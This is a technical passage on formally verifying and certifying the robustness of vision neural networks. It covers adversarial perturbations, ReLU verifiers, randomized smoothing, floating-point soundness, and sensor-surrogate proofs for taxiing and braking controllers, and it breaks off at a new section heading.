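A bound from labelled samples covers only images from the same source as the samples, so it doesn't cover adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to make a network err. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer.

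Tests with random noise can miss such changes. Julian and colleagues compared random disturbances with ones computed by a verification tool on their simulated taxiing aircraft, changing each pixel by at most 0.035 (on a scale from 0 to 1). When they tried 5,000 random disturbances of each image and used the most harmful one, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline. The computed disturbances drove it more than 10 m off by darkening the lines along the taxiway's edges. They worked only when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes.

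A robustness certificate proves that replacing a recorded image with any image within distance δ of it changes the estimate by at most ε.

The distance is usually either the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Distance is symmetric, so the certificate also works when only the altered image is available. If the certificate holds around the image the camera delivered, and that image was altered by at most δ, the network's estimate for the unaltered image would have been within ε of its estimate for the delivered one.

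A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It is sound if every statement it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement of this kind.

### A two-neuron network by hand

Most verifiers are designed for networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Consider an invented network with two such neurons:

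h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ + h₂.

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are the changes to two pixels, each between −1 and 1 grey level, and y is the resulting change in a position estimate, in centimetres. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

*Interval bounds* follow the range of each number through the network. Both sums, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The bound on y is correct but too loose, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 2, although h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

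*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. If a neuron's sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is never above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives h ≤ (z + 2)/2 for both neurons. When the two lines are added, x₂ cancels:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound is better but still above 2.5.

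*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases in which a neuron is definitely on or off, so that its output is exactly z or 0:

- If x₁ + x₂ < 0, then h₁ = 0, and the line for h₂ gives y ≤ 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, but the line for h₂ still gives only y ≤ 3. This case needs another split.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ < 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

So y is at most 2 in every case, which proves the statement. The bound is exact, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2.

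Larger networks also need a line below each neuron's output, because some outputs enter the next layer with a negative weight. Any slope a between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, h ≥ az. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound and runs the calculation for many cases at once on a graphics processor.

### Why exact proofs can take so long

If k neurons could each be on or off, there may be 2ᵏ cases. The taxiing network of Julian and colleagues has only 32 ReLU neurons, but that allows about 4.3 billion cases. In practice there are far fewer, because most neurons stay on or stay off under small changes to one image. The researchers still used as few neurons as they could while preserving accuracy, partly to make verification faster.

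Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that could quickly verify every such network could also be used to quickly solve a large family of combinatorial problems that have no known fast solution.

One such puzzle is to decide whether all the conditions in a list, such as "A or not B or C", can be true at once. Let the network's inputs a, b and c be 1 when A, B and C are true and 0 when they are false. The neuron max(0, b − a − c) then outputs 1 if the example condition fails and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per condition, the sum of the outputs is 0 only when every condition holds, and a few more neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. To prove that no permitted input brings the sum to 0, a verifier must therefore prove that the puzzle has no solution.

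*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 100 networks of this kind, half with a solution and half without. Because the right answers are known in advance, the test can expose verifiers that give wrong answers.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out quick proofs for particular networks. A verifier can also avoid long searches by returning "unknown", but then it is no longer complete.

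### What current verifiers can prove

The 2026 competition, whose results the organisers presented in July, had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. Each problem had a time limit, often a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

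Specialists tune these tools, so an engineer with a new network may get worse results. The competition included a simple verifier, SuperSimple, to estimate what a non-expert could achieve. It searches for counterexamples and applies linear relaxation without branching. It solved 1,551 problems, but only 544 of them by proof.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but network size is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some of this network's problems allow only one pixel of an image to change. On two much smaller image classifiers, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems. Those 200 problems excluded images that a basic method could already verify.

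Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify. They usually score these networks by certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the class. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks trained this way, which he describes as state of the art, to the competition. He tested each on 10,000 images, either 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes (TinyImageNet). The table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy for each setting.

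| Images | Largest change per pixel, in grey levels | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

Protecting against larger changes lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Some of the gap between the last two columns is due to the verifier's limits. For a wider CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at 2 grey levels was only 60.28%, but the verifier had not finished 14.33% of the proofs after 1,000 seconds. If all of these had succeeded, the wider network would have scored 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the network in the table, so it is not known which network is more robust.

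Results for object detection are more modest. The competition's detection problem uses a simplified YOLOv2 detector on 52 × 52 pixel images. The verifier has to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object with enough confidence. A detector could meet this requirement while also reporting objects that don't exist.

For pose estimation, a bound in pixels must be converted into a bound in metres. If a verifier proves that each side of a car's outline moves by at most half a pixel, the car's apparent width changes by at most one pixel. The effect of a one-pixel change on the estimated distance grows with the square of the distance, so the same proof may satisfy a contract for nearby cars but be too loose for distant ones.

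### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. It replaces the network with a program that adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common class.

Let the noise on each pixel value be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let pA be the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy of the image as A. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance t, the centre of the distribution of noisy copies moves by the same distance. We want to know how far this can lower pA.

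The noisy copies that lead to class A form a set with probability pA. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the set that loses the most probability is a half-space, with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. Only the noise along that direction matters, so the calculation has one dimension. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the boundary starts at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the centre of the noise. The move brings the centre closer by t, and the probability falls to

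Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − t/σ).

Class A remains the most common answer as long as this is above one half, which means t < R with

R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA).

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

A distance of 1.16 is small for an image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by at most 1.16/√150,528 = 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.76 of a grey level. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of √3 = 1.73, which is outside the certificate. Even this certificate requires the network to be right 99% of the time under noise whose standard deviation is half the full range of brightness.

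Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from samples. If the network assigns all of 1,000 noisy copies to class A, the 3/n rule gives pA ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R = 1.37. With 100,000 copies, R rises only to 2.01. Because the estimate comes from samples, the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. It doesn't require exchangeable images, because the program draws the noise itself.

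The same argument works for a numerical estimate if the program returns the median instead of the most common class. If the input moves by a distance t, the new median lies between the Φ(−t/σ) and Φ(t/σ) percentiles of the original noisy estimates. For t = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If they are 0.3 m below and 0.4 m above the median position (invented figures), no change of that size can move the smoothed estimate by more than 0.4 m. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues applied median smoothing to object detectors in 2020.

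### Add the error on the original image

A certificate bounds how much the output can change but not the error on the original image, so a bound on the perception error has to include both. An engineer can use conformal prediction to extend this bound to unlabelled images by adding the error and the certified change for each held-out labelled image, then ranking the sums. The resulting bound holds for the next image with the chosen probability, even if an attacker alters that image within the certified distance, provided the image was exchangeable with the held-out images before the attack.

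The certified distance still excludes many ordinary changes. A shadow that darkens 1% of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.2 moves the image a distance of about 7.8, more than six times the smoothing radius of 1.16. A slight rotation changes pixels along every edge, and a printed sticker can replace a whole area. Certificates that cover such changes have to be based on something other than the distance between images.

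### Rotations and camera movements

One number, the angle, describes a rotation. A simple method computes the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can have over a range of angles and gives these limits to an ordinary verifier. The proof then covers every image within the limits, including many that no rotation could produce, because the limits let each pixel vary independently. Widening the range of angles adds more of these impossible images, because a pixel near an edge may be black at one angle and white at another. When this is true of many pixels, the limits allow almost any picture.

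The range has to be small, as the competition's MetaRoom problems show. They apply this method to a network that recognises indoor objects while the camera moves, and typically limit the movement to 0.01 mm along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A verifier would need 4,000 such proofs for each recorded view to cover rotations of up to 1 degree in either direction.

Smoothing can also add random noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. If rotating an image twice gives the same result as rotating it once by the sum of the angles, the formula for R holds with σ and R in degrees. Digital images meet this condition only approximately, because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so a proof has to account for the resulting error.

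For the taxiing aircraft, there is also a question of what the output should do. If the aircraft turns by 1 degree, the correct heading changes by 1 degree, and a certificate that the estimate stays the same would prove the network wrong. The certificate has to compare each estimate with the true heading at that angle. It also has to assume that the camera doesn't turn on its mount, because no network can tell the two kinds of turn apart from a single image. (Proofs over whole scenes make the true state an input, which requires a model of the sensor.)

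### Printed patches

An attacker who places a sticker on the runway can change some pixels completely but can't change the rest. A certificate against such patches can therefore be computed by counting how much of the evidence a patch could affect.

Suppose a program cuts an image with 224 columns into 224 overlapping vertical bands, each 19 columns wide. One band starts at each column, and bands wrap around at the edge. A network estimates the aircraft's position from each band alone, and the program returns the median. A printed patch 20 columns wide touches at most 20 + 19 − 1 = 38 bands. Even if it makes all 38 estimates arbitrarily wrong, the median stays between the 74th and 151st smallest of the original estimates. If those two estimates are 0.6 m apart (an invented figure), the patch can't move the result by more than 0.6 m.

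The same limits apply in reverse, from the attacked image to the clean one, so the aircraft doesn't need to know where the patch is or whether there is one. For a classifier that takes a vote among the bands, the winning class is safe if it leads by more than 76 votes, because the patch could move 38 votes from the winner to the runner-up.

The proof assumes a single patch of limited width. It also gives a useful bound only if most bands contain enough information. A narrow band may show no runway markings, and its estimate would then be little better than a guess. Many such bands would spread the estimates out and loosen the bound. Wider bands contain more information, but the patch touches more of them. Defences against forged sensor signals use similar counting, with whole sensors in place of bands.

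### Are adversarial inputs unavoidable?

Some theorems prove that every network with a nonzero error rate has adversarial inputs. The half-space calculation for smoothing explains why. Suppose each of the d values in an image is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation 1, and a network fails on 1% of images. Among all sets of failures with that probability, a half-space keeps the other images furthest away. Even then, the images within distance t of a failure have probability

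Φ(t − 2.33),

where −2.33 is Φ⁻¹(0.01). Half of all images are therefore within 2.33 of a failure, and 99% are within 4.65. Two random images with 150,528 values are typically about 549 apart, so an attacker needs to cover less than 1% of that distance. Reducing the error rate helps only slowly. With one failure in a million, half of all images are still within 4.75 of one.

The weak point is the assumption that pixels are independent and Gaussian. Such images look like television static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a runway are closely related. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues assume more realistically that a smooth generator turns Gaussian numbers into images, and they bound the size of the change that is enough to alter a classifier's answer. The bound depends on how much the generator's output changes when its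 input does, so it may be loose for a particular camera. A changed answer isn't always an error, because the altered image may belong to another class.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, responds to claims that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. They found that in several standard datasets, images of different classes differ by more than the changes researchers usually study. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images therefore exists. This doesn't prove that training will find it, or that images outside the datasets are separated in the same way.

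Nearly identical images, discussed earlier, also limit the certificates possible for position estimates, however images are distributed. Suppose two images whose true positions are 2 m apart are a distance D from each other, and the network's estimates are within 0.5 m of the truth on both. The estimates then differ by at least 1 m. It can't be certified for both images that the estimate changes by less than 0.5 m within a distance D/2. Both certificates would cover the midpoint between the images, so the two estimates would have to differ by less than 1 m.

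### Does the proof cover the program that runs?

Proofs about networks usually use exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. The result can then depend on the order of the operations, and different processors and software libraries add the same numbers in different orders. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1.

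In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether such differences can break a certificate. They took images around which a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had certified a classifier as robust, and adjusted the brightness until the images only just passed verification. Then they searched within the certified distance for images that the running program classified differently. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network operation, and found one in 82 of the 320 cases.

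An implementation designed for speed accounted for 32 of the 82 contradictions, while another on the same type of processor accounted for 8. An engineer who replaces one library routine with a faster one could therefore weaken a certificate without changing the network.

The largest margin that the researchers overcame in these cases was only 0.00032 on the scale of the network's scores. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger distance than necessary guarantees nothing unless the rounding error is also bounded. A network can magnify that error, especially if an attacker has chosen its parameters.

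Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) examine this last case in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network with exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns every result the deployed program could produce. They prove that even interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up can miss a possible result if the program adds numbers in a different order from the verifier.

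One test of existing tools used digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on the number format or the order of operations. One classifier had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The test covered eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three set-ups. Each of the ten resulting configurations failed to detect at least two of the hidden behaviours. Someone has to plant such behaviour deliberately, so the result matters most to engineers who receive a network from an outside supplier.

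The two papers suggest several remedies:

- Fix the order of operations, the number format and the rounding rules in the deployed program, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then sound for that program. But many graphics processors run operations in an order that varies from one run to the next.
- Round conservatively throughout the verifier, and state which implementations the result covers. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact arithmetic, which would have to be used in the deployed program as well.
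- Restrict the network to a coarse grid of values, so that rounding to the grid removes any small differences between implementations. Researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

A verifier can also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one, and the least reliable tool gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and accept it only if it works. This catches a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so false proofs on hard problems can go unnoticed.

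Ladner and colleagues describe requiring verifiers to output their proofs as a longer-term goal. A much smaller program could then check each step, and engineers would only have to trust that checker. The checker would still have to model how the deployed program rounds numbers, or it would confirm a correct proof about a slightly different network.

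## Extend the proof from images to scenes with a model of the sensor

A robustness certificate covers the images close to one recorded image. For a taxiing aircraft, an engineer would rather have a proof that covers every position on the runway across a stated range of lighting. To prove such a sensor-model claim, researchers connect the camera model g, also called a sensor surrogate, to the perception network f and run a verifier on the combined program f(g(s, z)).

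A surrogate in front of the taxiing network reduces the verifier's inputs from 128 pixel values to the position, the heading and two numbers for everything else. Because the true state is now an input, the verifier can compare the estimate with it.

### A proof over every distance in a range

In the earlier example of a car 1.8 m wide, the formula for its apparent width in pixels can serve as a surrogate, g(d) = 1,800/d, where d is the distance in metres. Suppose a network estimates the distance from the apparent width w as f(w) = 45 − 5w/18 (an invented network for cars 20 to 25 m away). The combined program is

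f(g(d)) = 45 − 500/d.

The error, 45 − 500/d − d, is zero at 20 m and 25 m and reaches its maximum of 0.28 m at about 22.4 m. This proves a bound of 0.28 m for every distance in the range, but only for cars of exactly that width. If the width W can range from 1.6 to 2 m, it becomes an environment factor, with g(d, W) = 1,000W/d. The largest error is then 2.84 m, for a 1.6 m wide car about 21 m away.

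Verifiers usually work with ranges instead of solving for the maximum error. For the 1.8 m car, the true distance and the estimate both range from 20 to 25 m. A verifier that treats these ranges as unrelated can prove only that the error is at most 5 m. If it divides the distances into ten cells of 0.5 m and checks each one separately, the bound falls to 0.78 m. Many of the methods below divide the state space into cells to get tighter bounds.

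### Cameras described by geometry

The pinhole camera model assumes that light travels in straight lines through a single point. An object X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears F·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where F is the focal length in pixels. If the runway is flat and engineers know where its corners are, they can calculate where each corner appears in the image for any position and orientation of the aircraft.

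In *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), Ulices Santa Cruz and Yasser Shoukry use this model for an aircraft that lands by camera. They rewrite the camera formulas as a neural network and attach it to the landing network, which turns images directly into commands. Checking the whole control loop then becomes a series of robustness problems that existing verifiers can solve. Mitra and colleagues note that the camera model is specific to one environment, so a different environment requires remodelling and retraining.

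Their survey also covers a method that models the camera separately from the scene, which is a collection of triangles made with 3D design software. The method divides the vehicle's possible positions into image-invariant regions, where the camera records exactly the same image from every position. Running the network once on that image therefore gives its output for the whole region, however large the network is.

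The difficulty is the number of regions. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 2 cm sideways shifts a point 20 m ahead by one pixel. Over 22 m of crosstrack positions, one such point can create about 1,100 regions, and a hundred points can create 110,000, before the aircraft turns or rolls forward. The analysis took about an hour for the largest scenes tested, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A later version handles sets of images together and scales much better.

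### A pose estimator with a computed error bound

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses geometry to train a network as well as to check it. The network estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to a flat object of known shape. The paper's surrogate projects the object's corners into the image, colours each pixel that lies on the same side of every edge of a polygon, and combines several polygons into the finished black-and-white picture. All the surrogate's parameters come from the camera and the object, so it needs no training.

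The researchers test the network on a grid of poses. Let ε be its largest error on the grid, and let every possible pose be within η of a grid pose. Let L_g limit how much the image changes per unit of movement, and L_f how much the estimate changes per unit of change in the image. Moving from a pose to the nearest grid pose changes the image by at most L_g η and the estimate by at most L_f L_g η. The estimate at the grid pose is within ε of that pose, which is within η of the true one. Therefore

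error ≤ ε + η (L_f L_g + 1).

The published bound is slightly looser, because it adds to η the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. If up to n pixels differ from the ideal image, the bound grows by L_f √n. The guarantee holds only if the object is fully in view and no more than n pixels differ. A large obstruction or a general change in lighting can alter more than n pixels.

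The experiments used a slow-vehicle sign and a 30 cm by 10 cm model of runway markings. The grids had steps of 50 mm and 5 degrees, with about 1.6 million poses for the sign and over 5.7 million for the runway.

| Target | Median test error | Largest error on the grid | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, 0.35 to 1.5 m away | 57 mm, 1.7° | 375 mm, 16.0° | 434 mm, 21.8° |
| Runway markings, 1.2 to 4 m away | 128 mm, 2.5° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |

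A bound of 2 m is of little use when the camera is at most 4 m from the markings. Most of the bound comes from the network's largest error on the grid, so better training could reduce it.

Older geometric methods were often more accurate. One located the camera with a median error of 3.7 mm relative to the sign, but it gave a usable answer for only 84% of poses, and some of its orientation estimates were off by up to 66 degrees. The sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, which can cause errors in such methods. The network's operating domain excludes the turned views, and its largest test error for the sign was 11.5 degrees.

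Santa Cruz and colleagues set L_g to 1 in their proof, but no finite L_g exists for a black-and-white image that changes at all, because a tiny movement can flip a whole pixel. One can repair this step by counting how many pixels change between a pose and its nearest grid pose. At a distance of 1 m, moving their camera 50 mm sideways shifts the sign's outline by about 27 pixels. The sign is about 190 pixels high, so roughly 10,000 pixels change. The distance between the images is the square root of this, about 100, rather than the 50 that L_g = 1 implies. With the measured L_f of 0.165 mm per unit, the term L_f L_g η grows from 8 to about 17 mm. This is small compared with 375 mm, but a full repair would also have to account for the camera turning.

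For scenes with other objects, the researchers divide the poses into regions and mask out every pixel that the target cannot occupy from any pose in the region. The bound then holds if the clutter in the remaining pixels stays within the pixel limit.

### A learned camera for the taxiing aircraft

Geometry is less useful for modelling skid marks, worn paint or changing light, so Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a surrogate on images. They sampled 10,000 states of the taxiing aircraft along one 200 m stretch of runway, with positions up to 11 m from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off. They recorded an image of each state in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and reduced it to 8 × 16 grey values, the format the perception network uses.

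They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the generator receives the aircraft's position and heading and two random numbers, called latent inputs. These are meant to account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

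The researchers' best generator had a structure that most verifiers don't support, so they trained a simpler network of ReLU neurons to reproduce its images. They also tried training a simple generator directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only views between two dashes, a common failure called mode collapse. A proof that used this generator would not have covered views in which a dash is visible.

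The two latent inputs originally ranged from −1 to 1. The generator often produced visibly flawed images near the ends of this range, so the researchers limited both inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of the original latent square. They report that the smaller range did not significantly worsen the match with the training images.

They divided the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each spanning about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could output, over every state in the cell and every permitted pair of latent values. The equations of motion then gave a rectangle containing every possible next state, and the program listed all the cells this rectangle touched.

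The first property to prove was that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline. The program marks every cell beyond the edges as unsafe. It then marks every cell with a marked cell among its possible successors, and repeats this until nothing changes. Cells left unmarked are proved safe, but marked cells are undecided because the rectangles include states the aircraft may never reach.

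Katz and colleagues present the result as a map instead of a percentage. It shows that the aircraft is safe from any position on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. The undecided states are near the runway's edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little time to turn back.

The second property was that the aircraft moves towards the centre. The program started from all positions on the runway with headings within 10 degrees and computed the set of reachable cells step by step. The set shrank to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so no later step can take the modelled aircraft outside that region.

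To test the surrogate, the researchers searched, for each training image, for the closest image the surrogate could generate, keeping the state fixed and varying the latent inputs. Recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance of a generated one. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white, although the difference is usually spread over the whole image. In the worst match, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle.

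### Rounding errors in the proof

The rectangles in this method discard the relationships between variables, as in the car example, where treating the distance and the estimate as unrelated raised the bound from 0.28 to 5 m. The verifier computes a range of steering angles for the whole cell and then combines the extreme angles with the extreme headings, even if no single state produces both. Rounding the result up to whole cells adds more impossible states at every step.

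Cai and colleagues reduce both errors. Their analysis tracks which steering angle belongs to which state, and it can treat two steps of the control loop as one large network, so it rounds to cells half as often. From one starting cell, the original method gave 55 reachable cells after two steps, and theirs gave 25. For the full set of starting positions, the final region around the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240.

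The looser analysis was also sound, so the smaller region means only that the researchers can prove more about the same aircraft, not that the aircraft steers better. They could verify a slightly altered version of the system only with the more accurate analysis.

### The braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues introduced a harder problem in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the car's distance from the vehicle, up to 60 m, and its speed, up to 30 m/s. A grid of 100 × 100 cells divides the range of states. The controller takes a 32 × 32 pixel image and sets the braking 20 times a second. A GAN with four latent inputs generates the images.

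Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, not even the one for a car about 60 m away moving at less than 0.3 m/s. Such a car travels at most 1.5 cm in one step, but a cell is 60 cm long. A car at the near edge of its cell can enter the next one, and the analysis must then include every position in that cell. In the analysis, the car can therefore cross the whole 60 m in about a hundred steps, or five seconds.

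Combining three steps avoided some of this rounding and proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When the controller acted only five times a second, the undecided share fell from about 39% to 3.5%, because the car moves further per step and the analysis rounds less often. The slower controller was slightly worse at avoiding collisions.

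Most of the collisions would happen even with perfect perception. The car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs at least 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By the same calculation, even full braking comes too late to prevent a collision in about 32% of the grid.

Akinwande and colleagues resolved the rest of this benchmark in September 2026, using the same GAN. Their program first simulates many runs from each cell to look for collisions. If it finds none, it computes the reachable states forwards in time and splits the cell when the result is too loose. For the cells still undecided, it also works backwards from a collision to compute every state that could lead to one, then tries to show that at some intermediate step the car cannot be in any of those states.

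The program proved 6,536 cells safe, 3,774 of them by the backward analysis, and found collisions starting from the other 3,464. This took 1,043 GPU hours, almost all of them spent on cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

This answer is complete, but it applies to a GAN that imitates a camera poorly. Akinwande and colleagues compared the GAN's pictures with simulated camera images and found a structural similarity score of 0.449, where 1 means identical. The pictures had about the right average brightness but lost the structure of the scene. The GAN's training images are not public, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the simulated scenes.

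For the colour version of the benchmark, the researchers trained their own surrogate, a stochastic world model with 29,000 parameters. Its only latent input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, which they recorded with each training image. The surrogate's structural similarity score was 0.823, compared with 0.489 for a GAN with 3.86 million parameters.

With this surrogate, the program proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions from 3,498, so it resolved over 80% of the grid. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825 cells. The proof covers every height of the sun in the range but not rain or fog.

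The researchers had to replace the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. Within a limit of ten hours of computing, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with one of the original design and size. However, the larger network's average distance error was 0.17 m, less than half the simpler network's 0.38 m. An engineer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may therefore accept larger errors.

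For taxiing, they measured only how closely the images matched and did not repeat the safety proof. A world model with 231,000 parameters had a root-mean-square error of 0.032 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.041 for the GAN of Katz and colleagues. The GAN had an advantage because its training images included the test images.

### From the surrogate to the camera

All these proofs bound the error on surrogate images. To extend a bound r to the camera, suppose that every image o the camera can deliver in state s lies within a distance δ of g(s, z) for the same state and some permitted z. Suppose also that the estimate changes by at most L for each unit of distance between images. By the triangle inequality,

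|f(o) − s| ≤ |f(o) − f(g(s, z))| + |f(g(s, z)) − s| ≤ Lδ + r.

With r = 0.3 m, L = 0.5 m per unit and δ = 0.4 (invented numbers), the bound for the camera is 0.5 m. The surrogate image has to show the same state as the camera's image. If the camera's image resembles a surrogate image for a position 3 m away, the formula does not bound the error.

For the road sign, the extra term is small. Santa Cruz and colleagues found that corners in their generated images were up to about 3 pixels from the same corners in real camera images. If the outline of a sign 190 pixels high is shifted 3 pixels sideways, about 1,140 pixels differ, which is a distance of 34. With L = 0.165 mm per unit, this adds about 6 mm to the bound.

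The taxiing network is much more sensitive. An error of 0.041 per pixel over 128 pixels corresponds to a distance of 0.46. In tests by Julian and colleagues, changes of at most 0.028 per pixel, a distance of at most 0.32, were enough to drive a simulated aircraft off the runway. Differences between the surrogate and the simulator are not designed to do harm, and choosing the best latent values for each image would make them smaller. But the formula has to cover the most harmful difference of a given size, so Lδ may well exceed what the aircraft can tolerate.

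The word "every" in the assumption causes another problem, because researchers can compare the surrogate with the sensor only on a sample of images. The studies also measure the gap in different ways:

| Study | Comparison | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Corners of the sign in generated and recorded images | Real camera, several poses | Up to about 3 pixels apart |
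| Katz and colleagues | Each image and the closest generated image for the same state | 10,000 simulator images, also used for training | A distribution of distances |
| Akinwande and colleagues, taxiing | Each image and one generated image for the same state | 1,002 simulator images not used for training | Average error of 0.032 per pixel |
| Akinwande and colleagues, braking in colour | Each image and one generated for the same state and sun height | 2,487 simulator images not used for training | Average error of 0.118 per pixel |

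None of these results establishes δ, which is a maximum over all possible images. An average can be small even if a few images are far from anything the surrogate produces. The largest distance in a sample is more useful. If 1,002 independent new images all lay within δ of the surrogate's outputs, the 3/n rule would show with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such images lie further away. The result would then be a probabilistic claim about images from the same source. Distances on training images don't support even this weaker claim, because the surrogate was fitted to those images.

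Engineers can avoid estimating L by running the perception network on matching real and generated images and comparing its outputs. This usually gives a smaller gap than Lδ, because most differences between images affect the output less than the worst one would. But engineers have to repeat the comparison after retraining the network, while δ depends only on the sensor and the surrogate.

Either way, a proof about the control loop has to include the gap at every step. For the taxiing aircraft, a gap of 0.2 m in position and 0.5 degrees in heading would widen each cell's range of steering angles by 0.74 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.37 degrees in both directions. The program would then have to recompute the reachable cells, and some cells that were safe could become undecided. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with additional noise to future work.

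Mitra and colleagues describe a way to build real measurements into the surrogate itself. Their method starts with an ideal sensor model based on physics or a simulator, then uses real data to learn how actual readings differ from it. A generative model adds ordinary noise such as blur. For more disruptive errors, such as reflected lidar rays, a classifier predicts which parts of the reading will be wrong. The data still limit the combined model's accuracy, and its developers plan to include a statistical bound on the modelling error in the proof.

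## Keep the guarantee valid when conditions change

Labelled images and sensor surrogates reflect the conditions at the time the data was recorded. Those conditions can later change, for example when the days get shorter, a mechanic replaces a camera, or engineers retune the steering. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions that produced the data and those the system meets in use. Which guarantees still hold after a shift depends on what changed.

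### What can change

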